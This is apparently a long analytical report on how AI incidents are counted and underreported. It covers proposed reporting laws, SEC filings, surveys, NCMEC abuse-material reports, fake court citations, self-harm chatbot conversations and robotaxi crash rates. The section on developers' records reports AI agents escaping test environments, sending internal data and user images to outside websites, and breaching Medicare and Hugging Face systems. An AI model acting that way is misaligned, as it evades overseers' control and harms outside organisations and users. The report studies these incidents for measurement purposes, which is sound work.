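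Other bills would make reporting compulsory. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to notify the Department of Commerce of certain dangerous incidents, including models trying to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. In the most serious cases, the department would have to tell Congress within 48 hours. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* adds that penalties could reach $2 million per violation, with each further day a separate offence, and that reports would be protected from public disclosure. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to report serious safety incidents under uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It aims partly to avoid differing state rules, so it could displace the laws in California and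 New York.

None of these bills seems close to passing. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The White House task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. This statement may well influence companies that depend on the government's goodwill, but it doesn't specify who must report what, or the penalty for not reporting.

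### What listed companies tell investors

US securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Companies can face liability for misleading statements. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025, according to figures cited in *Whose Risks Count?* Two studies from the autumn of 2026 compared these disclosures with the incident databases.

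*Whose Risks Count?*, by Simeon Allmendinger and colleagues, combined the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. It matched them to 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had developed or used the systems involved. A language model assigned each incident, and each relevant passage in the filings, to one of the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. The study excluded most incidents because they involved no SEC-registered company. For the remaining 1,901, at least one company had filed reports both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether it had warned investors about that type of risk.

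| | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Risk type not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half of the incidents therefore involved a type of risk that the company did not disclose before or after the incident. For example, in November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, mentioned no matching risk before or after. In the same month, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but Alphabet's filings had already covered that type of risk.

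Disclosure varied widely by type of harm. Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as false answers, malfunctions and security weaknesses, but for only 2 percent of what the study calls social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, 29 percent of social system harms appeared to have prior disclosure, compared with 1 percent in the real data, so random matching does not explain the gap.

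Disclosure also varied by company. Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93 percent of its incidents, mostly by warning about accidents involving its driver-assistance features. The figure was 44 percent for Alphabet, 41 percent for Meta, and 17 percent across the 137 companies outside the eight with the most disclosed incidents. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell quickly, from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, although disclosure of social system harms hardly improved.

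A company can warn of a risk in general terms without reporting that it has already occurred. Companies reported the incident in an SEC filing in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7 percent. In another 23, they revised an existing warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved. Of the 845 incidents with disclosure both before and after the event, companies left the warning unchanged in 378 and in 368 made edits that added nothing about the risk. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

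The 50 percent figure depends on how strictly one defines a match. With seven broad risk categories instead of 24, 42 percent of incidents had no matching disclosure. When a warning about any AI harm counted as a match, the share fell to 26 percent. The sample also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which has more incidents in the data than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Anthropic was also excluded, but it filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, so researchers will be able to compare its future filings with its incidents.

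Chincholikar and Chawla asked whether an investor could recognise a specific AI incident in a company's filings. They took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 to 21 US-listed companies. They searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

Only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3 percent, were identifiable in company filings. In three more cases, the company mentioned a lawsuit or another legal consequence but didn't describe the incident in enough detail to identify it. For 278 incidents, the researchers found only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and for 22 they found nothing related. To check for missed disclosures, they read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the 300 incidents in these last two groups and found no disclosures they had missed.

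The two studies report different rates of general warnings. Chincholikar and Chawla found at least some related language for 285 of the 307 incidents, or 93 percent, compared with about 50 percent in *Whose Risks Count?*. Most of this gap probably comes from Chincholikar and Chawla's looser rule, which let a passage match either the technology or the harm. If the general warnings had to match both, their figure would fall to about 30 percent. The results for specific incidents are very close, at 1.3 and 1.7 percent, but they are not independent, because both studies use the AIID and a few large technology companies dominate both samples.

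Neither study shows that companies broke the law. A misleading image in Google Search may harm someone yet be far too minor to matter to Alphabet's investors. Companies may also have disclosed incidents in blog posts or to regulators, which neither study would count. The low percentages therefore show that securities filings are a poor source of incident reports, but they are weaker evidence of how often companies conceal failures.

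McGregor expects liability to discourage companies from documenting harm, whereas *Whose Risks Count?* concludes that companies disclose a type of harm mainly when someone can make them pay for it. It recommends that authorities use fines to make harms to the public a financial risk for companies. Both claims can be true because they concern different documents. A general warning that AI may cause accidents helps protect a company from investors who later say it misled them, but a detailed account of one accident could help the victim sue. Stronger liability could therefore produce more warnings without more incident reports.

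The few incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla could identify fit this pattern. Nearly all the substantive disclosures involved large financial effects or formal legal action, including losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business. The severity of the harm made no detectable difference to whether companies disclosed it. They disclosed an incident or its legal consequences in two of 42 severe cases and four of 215 limited ones. But with only seven such disclosures in all, the study would probably have missed even a threefold difference between the two groups.

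## Evidence on how much goes unreported

Some organisations see AI failures that never reach the public databases. Companies know about many of their own incidents, online platforms report child abuse material to a US clearing house, judges describe invented citations in their rulings, and AI developers keep records of how their models behave. Most of these sources' figures are far higher than the AIID's. But dividing them by the AIID's 362 incidents for 2025 would not give a rate of underreporting, because each source counts different events and has gaps.

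### Surveys of organisations

Stanford's AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey have surveyed organisations about AI incidents two years running. Stanford HAI reports that the share that said they had experienced one was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Another 3 to 5 percent did not know. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), the second survey ran from December 2025 to January 2026 and drew about 500 responses from people who oversee or specialise in AI governance, risk management or investment. Its results use the OECD's definition of an incident, which excludes near misses. The survey had no respondents in China.

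Eight percent of 500 is only about 40 organisations, so the breakdown of how many incidents each one had depends on a small group.

| Incidents per organisation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 42% | 29% |
| 3–5 | 30% | 50% |
| 6–9 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 or more | 11% | 8% |
| Unknown | 5% | 0% |

Stanford HAI interprets these answers as an increase in incidents, while McKinsey describes their frequency as stable. The full distribution fits McKinsey's reading better. Many organisations moved from one or two incidents to between three and five, but fewer reported ten or more. Using the lowest number in each band and excluding the unknowns gives an average of 3.4 incidents per affected organisation in both years. The rise from 30 to 50 percent could also be partly chance. If about 40 organisations answered this question in each round, the rise was from 12 organisations to 20.

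The same method gives a rough comparison with the AIID. The 40 or so affected organisations together had at least 130 incidents, more than a third of the AIID's worldwide total for 2025. If those incidents all fell within one year, the AIID must be missing a great many of this kind, since 500 organisations are a tiny fraction of those that use AI.

The survey cannot show how many incidents go unreported, because its respondents were not a random sample of the world's organisations. Several customers of one supplier might each report the same failure, and the OECD's definition includes harms too small for the AIID. The survey and the AIID also cover largely different events. A company's risk manager would know about a faulty system in their own office, but not about a pensioner who lost savings to a deepfake, and such frauds make up much of the AIID.

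Six months earlier, McKinsey had asked a broader question and got a very different result, with 51 percent of respondents reporting at least one negative consequence from AI use, according to IDM's *McKinsey: Few Organisations Fully Scaling AI Despite Uptake*. Inaccuracy was the most common, at 30 percent, and 10 percent mentioned cybersecurity. McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people at all levels of their organisations between 25 June and 29 July 2025, according to its *The state of AI in 2025* (2025).

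The wording of the questions probably explains most of the gap between 8 and 51 percent. A wrong figure that an employee spots and corrects counts as a negative consequence, but it injures nobody and breaks no law. The respondents also differed. A daily chatbot user sees small errors that never reach the person in charge of AI governance, who may know of a legal complaint that other staff have not heard about. Anyone who quotes a share of companies "affected by AI failures" therefore needs to quote the survey question too.

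The larger survey also shows why a low figure can be misleading. McKinsey's "high performers", the 109 respondents who reported the greatest financial benefit from AI, were more likely than others to report negative consequences. Alexander Sukharevsky, a McKinsey senior partner, told IT Brief UK that high performers probably use AI for critical work that requires sensitive monitoring. They are also more likely to have set rules for when a person must check a model's output. Organisations that check more will find more errors, even if their systems are no worse. The 8 percent is best read as the share of organisations that noticed an incident and recognised it as one.

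### Reports of AI-generated child abuse material

US law requires online companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material to report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI in January 2023. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 such reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025.

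Most of the last figure has little to do with harm caused by AI. Amazon's AI division submitted 1.1 million of the reports after detecting possible abuse material in datasets for training AI models, and these contained nothing police could act on. The AIID would not normally count such cases, because the problem was in the data. A later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* leaves these reports out and puts the 2025 total at more than 400,000.

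| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 (at least) |
|---|---|
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it from an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to an existing abuse file without text prompts | 145,000 |
| Material that companies found in training data, other than Amazon's 1.1 million reports | 12,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000 |
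| AI involved, but unclear how | 200,000 |

The first three rows add up to the 182,000 reports that NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes to offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate such material. The figure for 2025 can be 7,000, 182,000, 400,000 or 1.5 million, a more than 200-fold range, depending on which reports one counts.

Even the smallest of these figures is far above any count in the incident databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* counts 316 incidents of child sexualisation across all three collections and all years. The AIID's group for sexual images and harassment, which includes adult victims, gained 23 entries between February and July 2026. However, a single entry about Grok could stand for many thousands of images, while several reports to NCMEC may concern the same user or file. Companies submitted 29.4 million images to the CyberTipline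 in 2025, for all kinds of exploitation, and only 48 percent of them were unique.

Companies also fail to recognise much of this material as AI-made, which is direct evidence of failure at the attribution stage. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos in the reports as AI-generated. The companies that sent them had flagged just over 11,000, about one for every 14 the staff labelled. NCMEC had added an option to flag AI-generated material to its form in October 2023.

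NCMEC's figures for other crimes show how much a legal duty to report can change a count. The 2024 US REPORT Act required companies to report online enticement of children and child sex trafficking, as they already had to for abuse material. In 2025, reports of enticement rose by 158 percent and reports of trafficking by 323 percent. NCMEC considers the new trafficking figures a more realistic picture of a crime it had warned about for years. If governments introduce a general duty to report AI incidents, the official numbers could easily jump in the same way without any change in how often AI causes harm.

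Of the more than 2,000 companies registered with the CyberTipline, just over 300 sent reports in 2025, and five of those accounted for over three quarters of the total. One company's decision to scan more thoroughly can therefore change the national figure, as Amazon's did.

### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes invent court rulings that look real, and lawyers and people representing themselves have cited them to judges. In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting decisions in which judges responded to such citations. He includes a case if the court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. He warns that the full number of false citations must be larger than his count.

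The collection held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90 percent of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). That is roughly 640 decisions from 2025, well above the 362 incidents of every kind that the AIID listed for the same year. By 23 November 2026 the collection had grown to 2,334 decisions, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (ABA Journal, 2026).

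Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list in October 2026 and counted the American cases involving lawyers. There were four from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to that point. Another 885 American cases involved people without a lawyer. The record names an AI tool in only 117 of the 587 lawyer cases, so attribution to a particular product is weak here as well.

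Charlotin logged 897 court cases for the first half of 2026. Between February and July, the AIID added 29 entries to its broader group for false citations and other errors in formal documents and journalism, or about one entry for every 30 court cases. Secrecy explains little of this gap, because the court decisions are public.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the AIID's editors choose to include. They have little reason to write up the five-hundredth false citation. The cases also vary in severity. Many ended with a warning to someone who had no lawyer, but in April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist. The editors might reasonably list the Quebec case and leave out many of the warnings.

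Charlotin's collection includes a false citation only if someone checks the reference, the judge addresses it in a decision, and Charlotin or a correspondent finds that decision. Nobody knows how many false citations have gone unchallenged. The people in the collection may also be unrepresentative. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined a sample of 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that the firms were overwhelmingly solo or small practices. Small firms may make this mistake more often, or larger firms may catch it before filing.

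British figures differ because collectors use different rules. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found at least 25 cases from 2026 by searching published judgments in England and Wales. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) lists some of them. In one, a barrister in a £16 million dispute between oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had made up. In another, a police officer had used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement, which is a misuse of AI but not a false citation.

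This is also the only area where the count seems to be falling. According to Robert, Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

Cases added late make the decline less certain. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026 if he sorts them by decision date. The collection held only 712 at the end of 2025, so he must have found about 230 of those older cases afterwards, an increase of about a third. Part of the apparent fall may disappear as he finds more cases from the 2026 quarters.

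### Developers' own records

AI developers test their models before release and monitor them in use, so they see behaviour that nobody else does. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 26 September 2026, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes from recent months in which a model had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The number came from unnamed sources, who said it could grow much larger.

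Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The larger number covers two companies and mixes tests with real use, so it does not show that OpenAI disclosed fewer than one in a thousand of its incidents. Some of the tests were deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The larger number also includes attempts that failed, and most of the episodes are not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies.

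Test results alone can produce very large counts. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to leave its closed test environment in 1.5 percent of runs in one evaluation, which used tasks that a model could not complete any other way. Mills notes that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. At 1.5 percent, 700,000 runs would yield about 10,500 attempts. Most runs are not designed to provoke such behaviour, so the true overall rate is probably lower. The AIID would normally exclude all of these attempts.

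Comparing the developers' records with public counts requires knowing how many of the episodes affected an outsider. If there were 20,000 episodes and one in 100 affected an outsider, there would be 200 such events, about ten times the number OpenAI has published. If the share were one in 1,000, there would be 20. The companies have not published this share, so the Axios figure is compatible with either a large disclosure gap or a small one.

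The cases that did affect outsiders are better evidence. The table shows four, taken mainly from *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter summary of the press coverage.

| Affected party | Date of the event | Made public | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Trade and Development's data site | April to June 2026 | September 2026 | More than 16,000 requests from OpenAI agents |
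| Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | June 2026 | September 2026 | Breach of a data portal |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 2026 | Breach of the company's systems |
| ChatGPT users | Before 25 September 2026 | 25 September 2026 | 53 of their images posted on outside websites |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face breach the most severe incident the company had seen. The Australian government did not learn of the June Medicare breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the Medicare breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, a database that relies on public sources could not list the breach, even though it had reached a government's health system.

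The number 19 is also hard to interpret because one published case can contain many events. Parekh reports that OpenAI disclosed dozens of incidents in which its agents had sent internal data to outside websites, and the 53 images were only part of that. The UN case could count as one incident or as 16,000 unwanted requests. An AIID editor would probably create a single entry.

The companies seem to detect incidents unevenly. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring detected within 15 minutes that an agent had got out of its test environment, though staff took two and a half hours to stop the training run. Outside researchers helped to uncover the activity on the UN site months after it began. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had reviewed past episodes more slowly than it would have liked. The companies' records may therefore be incomplete too.

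Insurers could eventually provide another source of evidence, because businesses have a financial reason to tell them about losses, but for now they have little data on AI incidents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, write that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing policies for cyberattacks, professional errors and general liability, which do not mention AI. An insurer could therefore pay for an agent's mistake and record it as an ordinary professional error. The report, whose contributors include insurers and the AIID's founder, McGregor, recommends a shared database that combines public incidents with private data from policyholders. It cites the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data on medical malpractice claims and helped to sharply reduce deaths.

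### What drug safety systems miss

Medicine is one of the few fields where researchers can measure underreporting directly. Many countries have long had systems for doctors to report suspected side effects to a regulator. Researchers can monitor a group of patients closely, count the side effects they find, and check how many the doctors reported.

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94 percent of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent. In general practice, the median was lower for serious reactions (80 percent) than for all reactions (95 percent). In hospitals, about 95 percent of serious reactions went unreported.

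A reporting system can therefore miss most of the cases it is meant to collect, even with official forms, trained reporters and a regulator that wants the information. AI incident reporting has fewer of these advantages. A doctor usually knows which drugs a patient has taken, but a person who is refused a loan may not know that a model was involved. The share of such private harms that goes unreported is probably at least as high as for drug reactions.

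It would still be a mistake to apply the 94 percent to the AIID. If its 362 incidents for 2025 were 6 percent of the true number, the total would be about 6,000. But the drug studies vary widely, and the total would be about 2,000 if 82 percent of incidents went unreported and about 18,000 if 98 percent did. These estimates also depend on the assumptions that journalists notice AI incidents as often as doctors report side effects, and that a robotaxi crash in San Francisco is no more likely to be listed than a wrong answer in a clinic.

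### Why no single multiplier works

Other sources do not show growth similar to the AIID's, as they would if the AIID missed a constant share of all incidents. If that share were constant, the AIID's total would at least rise and fall with the true number.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the AIID | 233 | 362 | 1.6 times |
| Surveyed organisations with an incident | 8% | 8% | None |
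| AI-linked reports to NCMEC, with Amazon's 1.1 million left out for 2025 | 67,000 | More than 400,000 | About 6 times |
| US court cases over lawyers' false citations | 14 | 207 | About 15 times |

Some of these differences are real, because lawyers adopted AI tools quickly and offenders gained access to better image generators. Others come from how the data is collected, since Charlotin began his search only in April 2025 and the companies that report to NCMEC improved their detection. Nobody has separated the two effects, and their sizes probably differ from row to row.

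The databases miss many incidents. There are dozens of public cases of false citations for every AIID entry, and reports of AI-generated abuse material outnumber entries by thousands to one on some definitions. However, most of the known breaches of outside systems by developers' own agents may already be public. Correcting the counts accurately would require a different factor for each kind of event and each year.

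## Separating harm, use and reporting

The AIID's yearly total can rise because people use AI more, because each use does more harm, or because more of the harm reaches the database. Epidemiologists face the same problem when reported cases of a disease go up. Mengesha and colleagues borrow the epidemiologists' approach of estimating the number of opportunities for harm separately from the amount of harm.

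### A count as a product of three factors

Exposure (E) is the number of opportunities for harm in a year, such as conversations or miles driven. The harm rate (h) is the number of harmful events per opportunity, so E × h is the number of harmful events. Only some of these pass all six filters and become documented incidents. If the chance of that is the reporting probability (p), the expected count (D) is:

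D = E × h × p

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot, one in 10,000 does harm, and 2 percent of the harmful ones get into a database. That gives 1,000 harmful conversations and 20 documented incidents.

Dividing the equation for one year by the equation for the year before gives the growth of the count:

D₂ / D₁ = (E₂ / E₁) × (h₂ / h₁) × (p₂ / p₁)

The growth factors multiply, so if use doubles, the harm rate halves and reporting doesn't change, the count stays the same. The AIID's initial counts rose from 233 for 2024 to 362 for 2025, a factor of 1.55. A 55 percent rise in any one factor would explain the whole increase if the other two stayed constant, but so would many combinations of changes.

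| Possible explanation | Exposure | Harm rate | Reporting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only use grew | × 1.55 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Only the harm rate grew | × 1 | × 1.55 | × 1 |
| Only reporting improved | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.55 |
| All three grew equally | × 1.16 | × 1.16 | × 1.16 |
| Use tripled, reporting stayed the same | × 3 | × 0.52 | × 1 |
| Use tripled, reporting probability halved | × 3 | × 1.04 | × 0.5 |

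The last two rows both show use tripling, but the harm rate nearly halves in one and rises slightly in the other. Nobody can distinguish these cases using only the incident count.

The equation works best for one narrow kind of event, because an overall harm rate can change when people switch between uses. Suppose chatbots cause one harmful event per million uses and AI agents cause ten. If agents grow from 10 to 30 percent of all use, the average rate rises from 1.9 to 3.7 per million, even though neither has become more dangerous. A change in how editors group events into entries would look like a change in the reporting probability.

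### Conversations about suicide and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues start from a narrow question with four parts: a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. In their main case study, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity arises when a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them, whether or not the user comes to harm. The timeframe is a calendar year, with 2024 compared to 2025.

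They prefer direct measurement from an authoritative source. If there isn't one, they combine partial sources, and if that doesn't work, they ask experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, they give no estimate. No public source counts these conversations, so they combined partial sources.

The most important is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the source of the figure of 0.15 percent of weekly users who show signs of possible suicidal intent. The calculation has five steps:

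1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18 percent of them were in the US.
2. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell from about 75 to about 60 percent. Dividing its US users by its share gives an estimate for all chatbots, which rises from 34 million weekly users to 243 million.
3. If 0.15 percent of them have such a conversation each week, that makes about 51,000 conversations a week at the start of 2024 and 365,000 at the end of 2025.
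4. Added up over each year, this comes to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
5. The assumed share of bad replies is 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. These shares come from OpenAI's test results for its successive default models.

The last step gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The table lists these estimates beside the matching entries in the AIID and AIM.

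| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Bad replies per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Matching entries in AIM | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| AIM cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |

On these estimates, harmful conversations increased by two thirds while the harm rate fell by 44 percent. The number of raw database entries increased six- to tenfold, so someone who looked only at those might have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous.

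Under the equation, the two sets of figures agree if the reporting probability rose 3.6-fold, from about 0.8 AIID entries per million harmful conversations in 2024 to three per million in 2025. Press attention to lawsuits over chatbots and suicide could well explain such a rise. But the estimate is fragile because it depends on only two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, half of which do not concern individual people. Mengesha and colleagues designed their software to give no trend when either year has fewer than three full matches. The databases also mostly record deaths and injuries, and only a tiny fraction of bad replies may lead to either.

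### Four trajectories

Mengesha and colleagues classify each question by the direction of exposure and the direction of the harm rate.

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating: more opportunities, each less harmful | Escalating: more opportunities, each more harmful |
| Exposure falling | Receding: fewer opportunities, each less harmful | Concentrating: fewer opportunities, each more harmful |

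They add a fifth result, unclassifiable, for cases where the evidence cannot establish one of the directions. The self-harm case counts as mitigating. That label is easy to misread, because total harm can keep growing in a mitigating case, as it does here. Total harm would fall only if the harm rate dropped faster than exposure rose.

Because all four estimates are uncertain, Mengesha and colleagues also calculated how much weight to give each possible classification. They judged that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew random values from these ranges many times and classified each draw, treating changes of less than about 5 percent as flat. They classified 59 percent of the draws as mitigating, 32 percent as unclassifiable and 10 percent as escalating.

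These weights differ from the shares of draws because Mengesha and colleagues reduce the weight given to the trajectories when draws point in opposite directions. Repeating the calculation with the published inputs puts about 82 percent of draws in mitigating and 14 percent in escalating, with the rest too flat to classify. Exposure rises in nearly every draw, so the trajectories' combined weight is roughly 82 minus 14, or 68 percent. The remaining 32 percent goes to unclassifiable, mainly because the draws disagree about the harm rate.

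### How much depends on the bad-reply shares

The fall in the harm rate comes from an assumption, not from incident data. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by an assumed share of bad replies, so dividing harm by exposure returns that share. Errors in the number of users or in the 0.15 percent would change the totals but not the rate, as long as they did not alter how the year's conversations were split between the older and newer models.

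The shares of bad replies are the weakest part of the estimate. They come from tests on conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad answers, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The share in ordinary use is probably far below 60 percent, and if so, the estimate of 4 million harmful conversations is far too high.

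The trend is more credible than the totals, because a test that exaggerates errors could still measure improvement correctly. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies falling short of its standards by 65 percent in real use, compared with the August version. The case study shows a similar relative drop of 60 percent, from 20 to 8 percent. But there is no such estimate from real use for the larger drop, from 60 to 20 percent, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

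Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o found 52 percent fewer undesired answers, but the case study's shares imply 87 percent fewer. The table below shows how much this difference matters, and how much depends on the assumption that other chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT, for which Mengesha and colleagues had no data. Exposure still triples in every row.

| Assumption | Change in harm rate, 2024 to 2025 | Growth in harmful conversations |
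|---|---|---|
| As published | −44% | × 1.7 |
| Only ChatGPT improved, with 65% of conversations in 2025 | −29% | × 2.1 |
| All chatbots improved by the clinicians' 52%, but only from October | −18% | × 2.5 |
| No chatbot improved | 0% | × 3 |

The harm rate still falls in the second and third rows, but the classification becomes much less certain. If the rate fell by 18 percent and the uncertainty factors stayed the same, "unclassifiable" would get about 73 percent of the weight. The published result is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that real conversations improved about as much as the test conversations.

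An average across all chatbots may also hide the people most at risk. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers. Companion services such as Character.AI are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with users. Character.AI had 45 million monthly users in 2025, far fewer than ChatGPT, so its conversations could have become more dangerous without changing the average much. Models can also behave worse in long conversations, and several of the reported suicides followed thousands of messages, but the case study gives every conversation the same weight regardless of length. OpenAI says its newest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable in a test of long conversations.

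The case study's estimate that exposure grew threefold is uncertain because it applies OpenAI's 0.15 percent figure to every week from January 2024. OpenAI published that figure in October 2025 and said it might change materially. A survey found that twice as many US adults used chatbots for health information in 2025 as in 2024. If users also became more willing to discuss suicide with a chatbot, exposure and the number of people who could have received a bad reply both grew more than threefold.

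### Crashes per million miles

The data on self-driving cars is much better. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, also publishes how many miles its cars travel without a human driver. Researchers can therefore count most of the harm and divide it by the number of miles driven.

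In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, those with the automation switched off and those that were not really crashes, which left 736. After reading the description of each one, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported 159 of them (22 percent) to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

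Those Waymo cars had 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 900,509 police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, based on only two Waymo crashes.

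Waymo has published newer figures, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes that injured someone, or 0.67 per million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. Waymo's count will keep growing as its fleet expands, even if the cars become safer.

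The human benchmark has to account for underreporting too, because drivers do not tell the police about every crash. Waymo raises the human injury rate using a federal estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74 percent below it instead of 82 percent.

Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Both comparisons leave out human crashes on freeways, so neither shows how the cars would perform there. Teoh and colleagues add that nearly half of the Waymo cars in their 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can do better than that average and still drive worse than a careful person. Deciding which crashes a reasonable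 person would report also requires judgement, though two of the three researchers had to agree on each case.

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. Human drivers in the IIHS study were in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so at that rate Waymo would have had about one in its 50 million miles. It had none, which is weak evidence either way. The same rate would mean about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles.

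Mengesha and colleagues tried to establish a trend for all US self-driving companies. They used 537 reported crashes and an estimated 57 million miles driven for 2024, and 1,021 crashes and an estimated 187 million miles for 2025. On those figures, crashes nearly doubled while the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. They gave "mitigating" a weight of 91 percent.

The mileage estimate for 2025 is uncertain because it depends on Waymo's share of the industry. Mengesha and colleagues averaged Waymo's 49 percent share of miles driven and its 68 percent share of reported crashes. Using each share separately gives a range of 4.4 to 7.5 crashes per million miles, still below the rate for 2024.

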